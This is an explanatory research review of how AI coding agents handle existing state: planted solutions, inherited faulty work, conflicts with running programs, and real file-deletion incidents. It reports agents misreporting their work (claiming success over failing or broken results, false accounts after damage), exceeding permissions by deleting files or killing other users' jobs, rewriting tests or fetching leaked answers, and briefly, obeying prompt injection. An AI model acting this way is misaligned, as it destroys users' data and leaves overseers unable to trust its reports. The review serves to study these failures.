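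It's less clear which property of the data mattered, because the two sets differ in tasks, tools and origin as well as breadth. A third model, fine-tuned on bug-fixing tasks, used the solution in 21.5% of SWE-Bench runs, compared with 14.8% for the broadly trained terminal model (one copy of each), so practice on the same kind of task evidently doesn't always make a model less attentive. The published results also don't include a rate of use for a copy without task-specific transcripts, so the narrow data may have suppressed the habit or the broad data may have strengthened it.

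The researchers also did not compare clean workspaces with cluttered ones. The experiment therefore suggests that training data affects whether agents notice unexpected files, but it doesn't show whether starting in clean workspaces during training causes agents to assume that other machines are clean.

One data preparation step could have discouraged all of the models from looking around. For each task, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b produce five transcripts and kept only the shortest successful one. If two successful transcripts differ only in a check that finds nothing, this rule always discards the one with the check, much as a penalty on turns would.

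### Transcripts in which nothing surprises the expert

Engländer and colleagues offer a different explanation. In an example transcript, the expert runs a command expecting a certain kind of result, and the result usually fits its plan. A model that imitates thousands of these transcripts learns to look for particular information and act on it, but gets no practice revising a plan in response to something it wasn't looking for. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit, but their experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

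They tried to train the opposite habit in three ways:

- They selected transcripts in which the agent's first turns were curious.
- They removed files partway through a transcript and put them back later, to imitate an environment that changes.
- They inserted hostile turns that forced the agent to recover the earlier state. The model saw these turns but did not learn to imitate them.

None of the three increased use of the planted solutions. The last two are some evidence against the simplest form of the explanation, because they supplied transcripts in which the environment contradicted the plan. But a missing file or a spoiled state stops the agent's work until it reacts, whereas it can ignore `solution.sh` and carry on. Training on surprises the agent has to deal with may not carry over to ones it can ignore. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and little detail about how much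 data they used, so they are weak evidence that such training can't work.

Standard fine-tuning may also weaken a model's ability to recognize unexpected output. The model reads the environment's output in each transcript but is trained to predict only the agent's reasoning and commands. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that also trains the model to predict the output, using 50,000 terminal transcripts in which output made up about 45% of the text. Standard fine-tuning made models worse at predicting terminal output, while training on both parts preserved this ability.

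The two kinds of model performed similarly until both went through the same reinforcement learning on Endless Terminals tasks. Afterwards, a small model trained on both parts solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for its counterpart. For a model twice the size, training on both parts gave slightly worse results on one attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better results over sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). The researchers planted no unexpected files, but a model that is poor at predicting what `ls` will print has little basis for noticing an odd line in the listing.

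*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions during a task, choose actions partly to learn from them, and retain the improvement. The paper cites the results with planted solutions as evidence that current agents discover information without learning from it. The results fit that view but can't establish it, because nobody asked the agents what they expected to see.

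Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that could fill this gap, in which an agent predicts an action's result and researchers score the prediction against what happens. If an agent predicted an ordinary project before running `ls` and then passed over `solution.sh` without comment, the test would clearly show that it had failed to revise its prior.

Rewarding exploration directly has worked better than the three failed remedies, though in simpler settings. Ye and colleagues, who found that the small model Qwen3-4B explored less after reinforcement learning on tasks alone, also trained a version that alternated between tasks and free exploration. During free exploration, they rewarded the agent for the share of discoverable facts it found. This version solved 77.2% of tasks on average, compared with 73.9% for the version trained on tasks alone. When both could explore before receiving the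 task, only the version trained to explore improved, scoring 79.5% compared with 73.5% for the other.

That is evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage agents to look around when they are rewarded directly for it. However, the agents were in text worlds, where nearly everything they could find was an ordinary part of the setting. The tests did not single out any fact that should have made the agents change their plan.

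### Whether newer models still do it

The planted-solution test used models that are now several generations old, and no later study appears to have repeated it. More recent work covers related behaviour.

Agents can fail to obtain information, or see it and not use it, even when nobody has planted anything. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They checked whether the agent had the information it needed before it took actions that changed the environment. On AppWorld, the agent had never obtained the information in 11 of the failures, and had seen it but not used it in 10. On ALFWorld, the figures were 8 and 20. The samples are small, and a language model classified the AppWorld failures.

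One of the AppWorld failures is close to a default-state assumption. An agent had to delete a payment card from every app that stored it. It deleted the card from one app and assumed, without checking, that no other app had it.

Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that reviews each such action before it takes effect. The reviewer points out relevant facts that the first agent has already seen and makes read-only calls to find missing ones. The reviewer and an instruction to explore early together raised GPT-5-mini's success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, improved by 10.8 points. Like the well-timed reminder on Terminal-Bench, the review draws the agent's attention to information it has already seen, just before that information matters.

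Agents do much better with information they are looking for. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave newer GPT and Claude models questions that they could answer by running a chemistry simulator. In the main conditions, models answered correctly in about 82% to 99% of cases once they had seen the correct value. Many errors came from truncating numbers instead of rounding them. The contrast with the planted solutions fits the idea that agents use their environment mainly to fetch what they expect, although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

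Newer models may also look for finished solutions. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad et al., 2026) found that three recent open models tried to retrieve existing answers in 55.5% to 91.0% of runs on coding benchmarks, but in only 0.9% to 14.2% when told to work independently. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports similar attempts on hard problems by nearly every model tested. Gui argues, but did not test, that models learned the habit from reinforcement learning in environments that leaked their answers. If so, agents learned to search thoroughly for answers because finding them earned a reward, and they could still overlook everything else.

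These findings would make the original test hard to interpret today. A model that opened `solution.sh` might have been looking for an answer from the start, and one that left it alone might have been behaving honestly. The planted solution is also correct, so the test counts every use of it as a success. An agent that trusted whatever it found would get a perfect score, even if it would also accept someone's faulty, half-finished work.

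The planted file was also helpful, and ignoring it destroyed nothing. Overwriting an old `.env` file after seeing it in a listing is a more serious mistake, and agents may be more careful when a file is at risk. A new version of the test could plant something useful that isn't an answer, such as a colleague's note saying that the web shop's live keys exist only in `.env`. Researchers could then count how often agents read the note, and how often those that read it still replaced the file.

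## Tests that start from leftover or conflicting work

The work that people and other agents leave behind is often faulty, unlike the planted solutions, and several recent benchmarks have agents start from it. The most carefully controlled of these, SWE-Residual, gives an agent a job that an earlier agent wrongly declared finished.

### Jobs that an earlier agent called finished

Li and colleagues took their tasks from Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long engineering tasks in code repositories. Three inexpensive models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, attempted the tasks with up to eight hours per run. The researchers kept a run's final state if the agent had declared the task complete and made real changes but failed the hidden tests. Two reviewers discarded cases where the agent hadn't made a coherent attempt, or where the tests asked for something different from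 the request. That left 207 states. The researchers rebuilt 198 of them in working order with the tests still failing, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

Rebuilding a DeepSWE state meant applying the earlier agent's changes to the original repository without committing them. The next agent can see the changes with `git status`, but no commit message explains them. For Terminal-Bench, rebuilding the state meant replaying the earlier agent's commands and saving the whole machine, including running programs.

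Five other models then attempted each task from both its clean state and the inherited states. The request, harness, budget and hidden tests stayed the same, and the prompt didn't mention an earlier attempt. The table gives success rates in per cent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Drop | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
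| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

Every model did much worse with inherited work, and on DeepSWE the ranking changed. Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from last place to second, while Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from first to third. The Terminal-Bench states come from only 21 tasks, so each model's drop there is four to seven tasks. The DeepSWE figures are considerably more reliable because they cover 90 tasks.

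Three of the models also failed 63.4% to 79.0% of the DeepSWE tasks they had solved from a clean start. Some of those failures would presumably have happened on a second clean attempt too, since a model that solves a hard task once doesn't always solve it again. The plain drops in the table don't have this problem.

### What the agents kept

In every DeepSWE run that started from inherited work, the agent looked at the earlier changes rather than assuming an empty directory. No agent discarded them all and started over, although git would have allowed it. In failed runs, the agents kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the earlier agent had written.

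Some of that is good behaviour, because uncommitted changes in a repository usually belong to somebody, and deleting them could do the same kind of harm as overwriting a `.env` file. But an agent can keep most of the earlier work and still compare it with the request. These agents mostly finished their failed runs with exactly the same tests failing, and all except GPT-6-Sol took fewer steps than from a clean start (typically 0.56 to 0.84 times as many).

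When models inherited an earlier agent's work, they often opened but didn't edit files that the correct solution changes and the earlier agent had left alone. They opened at least one such file in 37.6% to 64.0% of runs but changed one in only 6.7% to 15.0%. From a clean start, they changed at least one in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs.

In one task, on an encryption package, the inherited state failed 11 hidden tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash had passed all 11 from a clean start. From the inherited state, it inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files. Its final message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

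Li and colleagues count all of this as acceptance bias. They also report that runs that kept more of the inherited work succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often than runs that kept less, for three of the models. That comparison is partly circular, because an agent can rarely repair faulty lines without changing them.

In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol named the defect in the earlier work and tried to repair it, while three other models did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so being suspicious of earlier work is not enough on its own to complete the task.

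### Were the faults just hard to find?

The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and in 53.3% of the states only one to three tests failed. The agents may have distrusted the work and searched it properly but missed something small.

The 98.4% figure makes the inherited work look better than it was, because it includes tests of old behaviour that passed before anybody started. The models could produce the missing parts. They passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited state failed when they started clean, compared with 14.4% to 47.7% when they started from the inherited state.

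This shows that the models could usually write the missing code, but not that they could have found the fault. An agent that builds a feature from scratch works through the request and never has to find somebody else's omission. Finding one means checking the inherited code against the request, and the median inherited state adds 1,164 lines.

Agents seem to be bad at catching mistakes in existing code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real repositories. The agents built later work on mistakes they had failed to notice, and agents that reviewed the code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

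Tests in which the inherited work is sometimes correct provide similar evidence. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 reported bugs, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave agents the old bug report. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models tested changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. For 150 bugs, the researchers also ran a version with a wrong fix from a weaker model, where the agents should have changed the code. The table shows how often two of the models edited the code in each version. A model that could perfectly tell good fixes from bad ones would have a difference of 100 percentage points between the two rates.

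| Model | Instruction | Edited a correct fix | Edited a wrong fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or stop | 19.5% | 18.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or stop | 11.5% | 6.4% | −5.1 |

Neither model edited wrong fixes more often than correct ones. The longer instruction made both models edit less in both situations, but they still weren't good at telling wrong fixes from correct ones. The wrong fixes do come from harder bugs, since a weaker model had failed on all of them. Even when starting from the original code, these two models solved only 27.3% and 24.4% of those bugs.

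Agents that recognized the true state didn't always act on it, either. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug first, it realized in 79.5% of runs that somebody had already fixed it, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the instruction also said that it could report this and stop, it realized the bug was fixed in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%.

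SWE-Residual has no condition in which agents are told that the inherited work is faulty, which is the obvious way to separate misplaced trust from poor detection. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an older test that gives a hint of what might happen. It started five models, now long out of date, from failed Terminal-Bench runs by GPT-4o mini. Their average score was 11.2%, against 26.3% on the original benchmark, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model from a clean start, came third. Part of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since a model had already failed all the recovery tasks. Scores fell even when the models inherited only the changed machine. Adding a summary of the failed attempt lowered them further, and adding the full list of its commands lowered them most, so more information about the attempt clearly didn't help.

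*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared agents that built on earlier agents' changes with agents that built on the developers' own. Two-thirds of the repositories with agent-written history started with tests that earlier work had broken or never satisfied. In those repositories, only 1.9% of later changes ended with all the accumulated tests passing, versus 23.7% with the developers' history. Part of that gap is automatic, because the inherited failures count against the later change. Where the earlier agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. So agents can work well on top of other agents' code, but they mostly fail to fix the faults in it.

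Trust and poor detection may also feed each other. In the earlier inequality, a check was worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth. If a review finds an existing fault only with probability *r*, the condition becomes

*prL* > *c*

Suppose that a review costs 5% of the task's value and that missing a fault loses all of it. A perfect reviewer should look whenever more than 5% of finished-looking work is faulty. A reviewer that finds one fault in five should look only when more than 25% of it is. An agent that is poor at finding faults therefore has less reason to look for them, and training that charges for each turn could teach it not to bother. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested whether this happens.)

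The inequality also shows why a single benchmark can't establish how much an agent should trust inherited work. That work is all faulty in SWE-Residual (*p* = 1) and all correct in Gloaguen and colleagues' main test (*p* = 0). An agent that always left the code alone would fail every task in the first and pass every task in the second.

A better test would combine the two and vary what the agent knows. Some agents would get only the request, some would also learn that the inherited work fails a hidden test, and some would learn which requirement it fails. Misplaced trust would be the main cause if the warning alone recovered most of the lost performance, whereas difficulty finding the fault would be the main cause if agents recovered it only when told the exact requirement. The BOBA and bug-fix results suggest that the warning would help less than hoped, though GPT-6-Sol might do well with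 it.

### Duplicates, stale entries and interrupted jobs

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on existing state beyond code, in a simulated office with a task board, a calendar, email, files and scheduled jobs. An agent can issue up to 25 commands, one at a time, and succeeds only if the final state passes every check. The 362 tasks come from 17 scenarios, and many begin with work that is partly done, out of date or contradictory. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 45.3% of the tasks, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.5, completed 35.9%.

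Those averages conceal enormous differences between scenarios. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for five of them.

| What the agent has to do | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | o3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a setup is complete and report it | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add one missing item without duplicating others | 90 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
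| Resume an interrupted job | 17 | 33 | 47 | 33 | 43 | 87 | 90 |
| Replace an entry that is wrong | 0 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Prepare a release for approval | 3 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The first two rows are evidence that agents don't always assume an empty environment. The models nearly always left the existing task or calendar entry alone, whereas an agent that assumed an empty environment would have created a second copy and failed.

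The result shows that agents can respect existing state when a user points it out, but it is much weaker evidence about what they assume when nobody does. One instruction in the second row begins "Some of the London ops setup is already in place" and ends by asking the agent not to recreate it. One in the first row says that the setup should already exist and that the agent should leave it alone if it is right. Judging by the task numbers, the two scenarios also have only ten tasks each.

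The interrupted jobs make this more puzzling, because their instructions also reveal the existing state. In one, the user says work on a New York release "already has pieces in place", lists the items to check, and asks the agent to write a missing handoff file, send an email and leave the rest alone. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 17% of such tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a model inspects the existing state before it acts. Models that skip this step tend to create the board task and the calendar entry again, so they fail the check for duplicates.

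That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a worked example rather than a count of how often each model inspected first. If it is right, the weaker models made a worse error than assuming a default state, because they acted as if the existing work weren't there even though they had been told about it. It would also mean that the same model can respect existing entries in a short task and recreate them in a longer one, which a fixed belief about the environment would not explain.

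Every model failed when it had to replace a wrong entry. In one example, the board for a Seattle release holds an outdated, low-priority task. The agent has to close that task, create a corrected one and add a matching meeting to the calendar. Some models closed the old task and stopped, while others created the new one but left the old one open. The second failure looks a little like acceptance bias, except that the agent had already seen that something needed replacing.

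The old entry may not be the main difficulty, however. In the published example of the last scenario in the table, none of the items for the release exist yet, so the agent has to create them all. No model succeeded in more than 17% of cases in this scenario either. Many failures in ClawForge come from leaving out one of several required steps, whether or not anything was there before. Unlike SWE-Residual, ClawForge has no clean version of each task, so its results can't show how much the outdated entry lowers scores. Each model also ran the benchmark only once, so a difference of a few points between neighbours in the table means little.

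### When another program is using what the agent needs

Existing state may also be in active use. *CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a running program, the incumbent, already holds the port, lock, file or graphics memory that their task requires. Of its 268 cases, 20 concern everyday matters such as meeting rooms and reservations. In every case, the incumbent does real work. The researchers kept a case only if the agent's task worked while the resource was free, ran into problems while the incumbent held it, and worked again after the incumbent released it.

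The agent has enough privileges to stop the existing program, but it has no information about who owns that program or whether it is allowed to stop it. Xie and colleagues think the agent should first look for a way to finish its task without disturbing the program. If there isn't one, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide.

The experiment covered 17 models in three harnesses, for a total of 30 combinations. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the incumbent program failed a health check afterwards. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. A language model also read the transcripts and found deliberate interference in 57.1% of them, including attempts that failed. Its verdicts agreed with a manual audit in 49 of 50 cases. Interference was most common (84.0%) when both programs needed the same name, path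 or port, and least common (27.3%) when they only slowed each other down.

In 64.7% of runs, the agent explicitly recognized the conflict, so most of these agents didn't assume that they had the machine to themselves. Agents interfered in 68.5% of the runs where they recognized the conflict and in 36.1% of the runs where they didn't. About 44% of all runs therefore combined recognition with interference, and about 13% had interference without recognition. A default-state assumption could explain some of the 13%, and perhaps some accidental damage, but hardly the 44%.

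Xie and colleagues told some agents that the container was shared and asked them to avoid affecting existing programs. Deliberate interference fell by only about 7 percentage points, to 49.9% of runs. The drop should have been much larger if agents interfered mainly because they thought nobody else was there. Giving agents permission to stop local programs raised interference by nearly 8 points. Neither instruction had much effect on how often agents recognized the conflict.

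One case closely resembles the overwritten `.env` file. A user asked Claude Sonnet 5 to install a new signing secret for a small web service, and the agent replaced the old secret in a file called `runtime.env`. The running service still depended on the old secret and failed its health check. The agent's final message reported success and didn't mention the failure. The user had asked for the replacement, so the agent's mistake was overwriting the old secret without finding out what still used it.

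In other cases, the agent saw the incumbent's work but assumed that nobody needed it any more. GLM-5.3 had to publish an audio file at a path where a recorder was still writing. It read the existing file after it had grown, called it a "stale" placeholder and replaced it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B killed two training jobs after calling the graphics memory they were using "stale GPU allocations". Xie and colleagues give these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

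This looks like the opposite of the error in SWE-Residual, where agents accepted faulty code as sound. Here they dismissed active work as leftovers. Agents may interpret what they find in whatever way lets them finish the task, which would explain both errors. On this reading, they keep inherited code because it helps with the task and remove a recorder because it blocks the task.

The unnecessary bug fixes are harder to explain this way, because an agent trying only to finish could have stopped as soon as it saw the correct code. The reason may be that the correct fixes were already committed, so the agent had no changes to show until it made some. The inherited DeepSWE work was uncommitted and looked like a finished set of changes from the start, and Gemini-3.8-Flash even reported it as its own. An easy test would be to commit the inherited work in SWE-Residual and rerun the same models.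 If they then edited much more, acceptance bias would partly be a habit of stopping once there is something to submit.

### Linking these failures to training

All five benchmarks test finished models, so their scores can't show which stage of training is responsible for a behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues think unnecessary edits probably come from reinforcement learning on tasks that always require a change, but they didn't test this. The idea fits Endless Terminals, where an agent that correctly concluded there was nothing to do could never earn a reward.

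The other failures may have similar explanations. In a typical repository task, the existing code is sound apart from the reported bug, so an agent has little reason to learn to doubt it, which might produce acceptance bias. Most verifiers ignore side effects, so an agent would lose no reward for stopping somebody else's program, but it would usually lose the reward if it paused to ask the user.

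These explanations came after the results, though, and they are suspiciously flexible, since training in clean containers is supposed to explain both why agents edit correct code and why they leave faulty code alone. Other sources would predict much the same behaviour. Pull requests, which are common in pretraining text, mostly build on code that a team has already accepted. Human developers were not trained in containers, yet Li and colleagues point out that they also anchor on code they reuse.

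Differences between models help only a little in identifying which training sources are responsible. With the same requests and harness, Qwen-3.8-Flash lost 20.6 points on DeepSWE and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 53.5, so the size of the drop varies between models. But the two were developed differently in nearly every respect. The same model's behavior can also vary. When Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the same conflicts in Claude Code and in OpenCode, the decision whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one run on each side, so an unknown part of that difference is due to chance.

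A direct test would need an open model with saved copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers would run both copies from clean starts, from faulty inherited work and from correct inherited work. If the earlier copy checked inherited work against the request and the later one didn't, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If both accepted it equally, the habit of accepting it would predate reinforcement learning. The earlier copy would probably be worse at everything, so the comparison should use only tasks that both can solve from a clean start.

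Researchers could also change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a way to produce examples for this. The method saves the state of a terminal after a model's failed attempt, has a stronger model repair it, and keeps about 10,000 of the best repairs for fine-tuning. But the stronger model is told that the attempt failed, and the training examples include the failed history, so they teach a model to repair known failures, not to notice when work that looks finished is wrong. To test for acceptance bias, the examples would have to leave out that warning and include some inherited work that really is finished.

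## Deletions and other damage on real computers

People's own computers are full of leftover work, which researchers have to plant in a benchmark. Since early 2024, users have posted hundreds of accounts of agents damaging that work. These accounts show how bad the losses can be, but they seldom include what the agent had inspected beforehand, so it is often hard to tell whether the agent made a wrong assumption or some other mistake.

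### 614 folders that pointed elsewhere

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, running on Windows, to refresh a test copy of a project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives a fuller account in Russian. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. This script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy, and by the developer's count the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

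The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that has no files of its own and points to another folder on the disk. If `copy\data` is a junction to `project\data`, a program that deletes `copy\data\prices.csv` deletes the file in `project\data`. The safe way to clear such a copy is to remove each junction without touching the folder it points to. The agent's script instead left the junctions in place and deleted files in the folders they pointed to.

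The agent wrongly assumed that everything listed under a folder belongs to that folder. This is true of an ordinary folder tree, and it would have been true of most test copies. The agent could have run `dir /AL /S`, a harmless command that lists the junctions and other links below the current folder. The script could also have started with a dry run that printed the real location of every file it was about to delete. About 87% of those locations would have been in the live project.

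By the earlier inequality, this check was worth making even if such junctions are very rare. If the check takes two seconds and a deletion sets work back by just two working days, checking saves time on average as long as more than one copy in about 29,000 contains a link to live files.

This looks like a default-state assumption about a typical folder tree, but it may have been an ordinary programming error. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, attributes the deletion to a script that couldn't properly recognise certain Windows links, so the agent may have thought of links and written a faulty test for them.

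Training could have contributed in either case. On Linux, the usual command for deleting a folder, `rm -r`, removes any symbolic links inside it without touching what they point to. An agent that had practised mostly in Linux containers would have had little reason to learn that a home-made script on Windows might behave differently. And a verifier that checked only for a fresh test copy would not have penalised the loss of the project. But this is speculation, because nothing published connects this agent's script to its training.

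The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, which holds a project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

All of this comes from one person. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and SC Media UK's summary relies on TechRadar. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost.

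### Two lost home directories

Two deletions in August 2026 had similar results but different causes. These, too, rest on the users' own accounts.

In the first case, a user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete it. It instead deleted the user's whole profile folder, then wrote, "Sorry, typo." On Windows, that folder normally includes the desktop, documents and downloads.

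The agent seems to have confused two names for the same place. It was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder that Windows calls `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the Windows form and took the unfamiliar path for a temporary backup. If so, it had made a default-state assumption about the shell, and a stranger one about the folder, that something in an unexpected place must be its own. A plain `ls` would probably have settled the matter, since a profile full of somebody's documents doesn't look much like a backup made a minute ago. (A full backup of the profile would look similar, so comparing the path with the shell's `HOME` variable, which holds the location of the home directory, would have been safer.)

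The second user, Sebastien Guillemot, was trying to prevent this sort of accident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, his agents kept leaving files in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards. Fable proposed detecting which agents were still running, so that the script wouldn't delete files in use, but Guillemot found the code too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for flaws. The harness flagged the script as risky and downgraded the model to Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. While testing the script's safeguards, Opus 4.8 deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

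Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to a "variable collision". In general, that means two parts of a program use the same name for different values, so one part gets a value meant for the other. A deletion command meant for a test folder can then receive the path of a real folder.

This was a default-state assumption if the variable was already set before the script ran. A shell starts with some variables set, such as `HOME`, and an agent that reuses one of those names in a script has overlooked existing state. If both uses were in the new script, the mistake was an ordinary bug. Either way, the agent had not forgotten that the home directory existed, because the test was supposed to compare the deletion targets with it. Having the test print the paths would have exposed the mistake without deleting anything.

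The agent in the backup case misidentified a folder, while Opus 4.8 probably had the right folder in mind but passed the wrong path. Knowing more about computers in everyday use might have helped the agent avoid the first error, but preventing the second mainly requires safer testing.

Users can also be wrong about what caused the damage. One developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly discarding uncommitted work, but later traced the losses to one of their own tools, which kept resetting the directory to match a remote copy.

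### Counting public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the largest study of such damage, covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, so it predates the three cases above. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The study excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

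The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions.

The impact figures cover only the incidents and exploits, and exclude reports where the relevant fact was unknown. In 42% of these cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. This matters for hidden state because an agent that carefully lists its project directory still learns nothing about the rest of the computer. But 13 of the 42 percentage points are for secrets such as access keys, where the usual harm is a leak. The other 29 are for system files and users' other files.

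In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. The 68% figure describes what agents noticed after the damage and is weak evidence of what they had assumed before it. An agent will carry on unaware whether it has overwritten a file it never knew about or got a quotation mark wrong.

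The researchers found that the model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. A report can have several causes. These are the ones on the model's side:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files when asked to archive them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Searching the whole home directory for a file in the project |
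| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiping a drive because of a misplaced quotation mark |
| Instruction ignored | 38 | Skipping a rule the agent had acknowledged |
| Instruction lost | 28 | Forgetting a rule when the harness shortened a long session |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Obeying an attacker's text in a file or web page |

The first three causes make up a group called "wrong action", which covers 130 reports after allowing for overlap.

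None of these labels means "mistaken assumption about hidden state", so the study can't show how common that mistake is. The labels are based on what the agent did and what the user wanted, so nobody had to guess what the agent believed. The junction deletion could reasonably count as wrong scope, because the script deleted more than the copy, or as incorrect tool use, because it mishandled a type of folder. The 130 wrong actions are therefore only a rough upper limit on the default-state errors among these reports.

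### Which reports fit

Some of the published examples are easy to rule out as evidence that agents assume a clean, typical environment. An agent that deletes files when asked to rename them has misunderstood or disregarded the request, whatever it believed about the computer. The same is true of agents that rewrote a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code.

Quoting errors don't fit either. Docker, which sells container software, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it. The command left the `~` unquoted, which a shell interprets as the user's home directory, so it deleted that instead. Listing the directory first would only have confirmed that the agent had the right folder in mind, when it needed to know how the shell would interpret the command.

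Other incidents happened because the agent disobeyed its instructions. Docker also describes the case of Nick Davidov, an investor who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, at least 15,000 files. It could conceivably have mistaken the folder for temporary data, but given such narrow permission, it should have left alone anything it was unsure about.

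The study's other examples are harder to judge. In the one that may best fit the assumption of a clean environment, an agent installing a server that gives agents extra tools corrupted the user's settings file and then deleted it, losing the settings and access tokens for every other server. A new machine has no earlier settings worth keeping, so an agent following a routine learned from installations on new machines could well treat the file as its own to replace. But the agent may just as well have known what the file held and botched an edit.

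In another case, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The researchers give this as an example of wrong scope. The agent could also have believed that the directory was empty when it started, and therefore that it had created everything there. The two explanations call for different remedies, and only the transcript could distinguish them.

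A new round of coding the reports could get closer to an answer by counting a report as a likely default-state error only if the harm depended on something that existed before the agent started, the agent had not seen it before acting, and a harmless command would have revealed it. On that rule, the junction deletion probably qualifies, the folder named `~` does not, and the lost settings file qualifies only if the agent had not opened it first.

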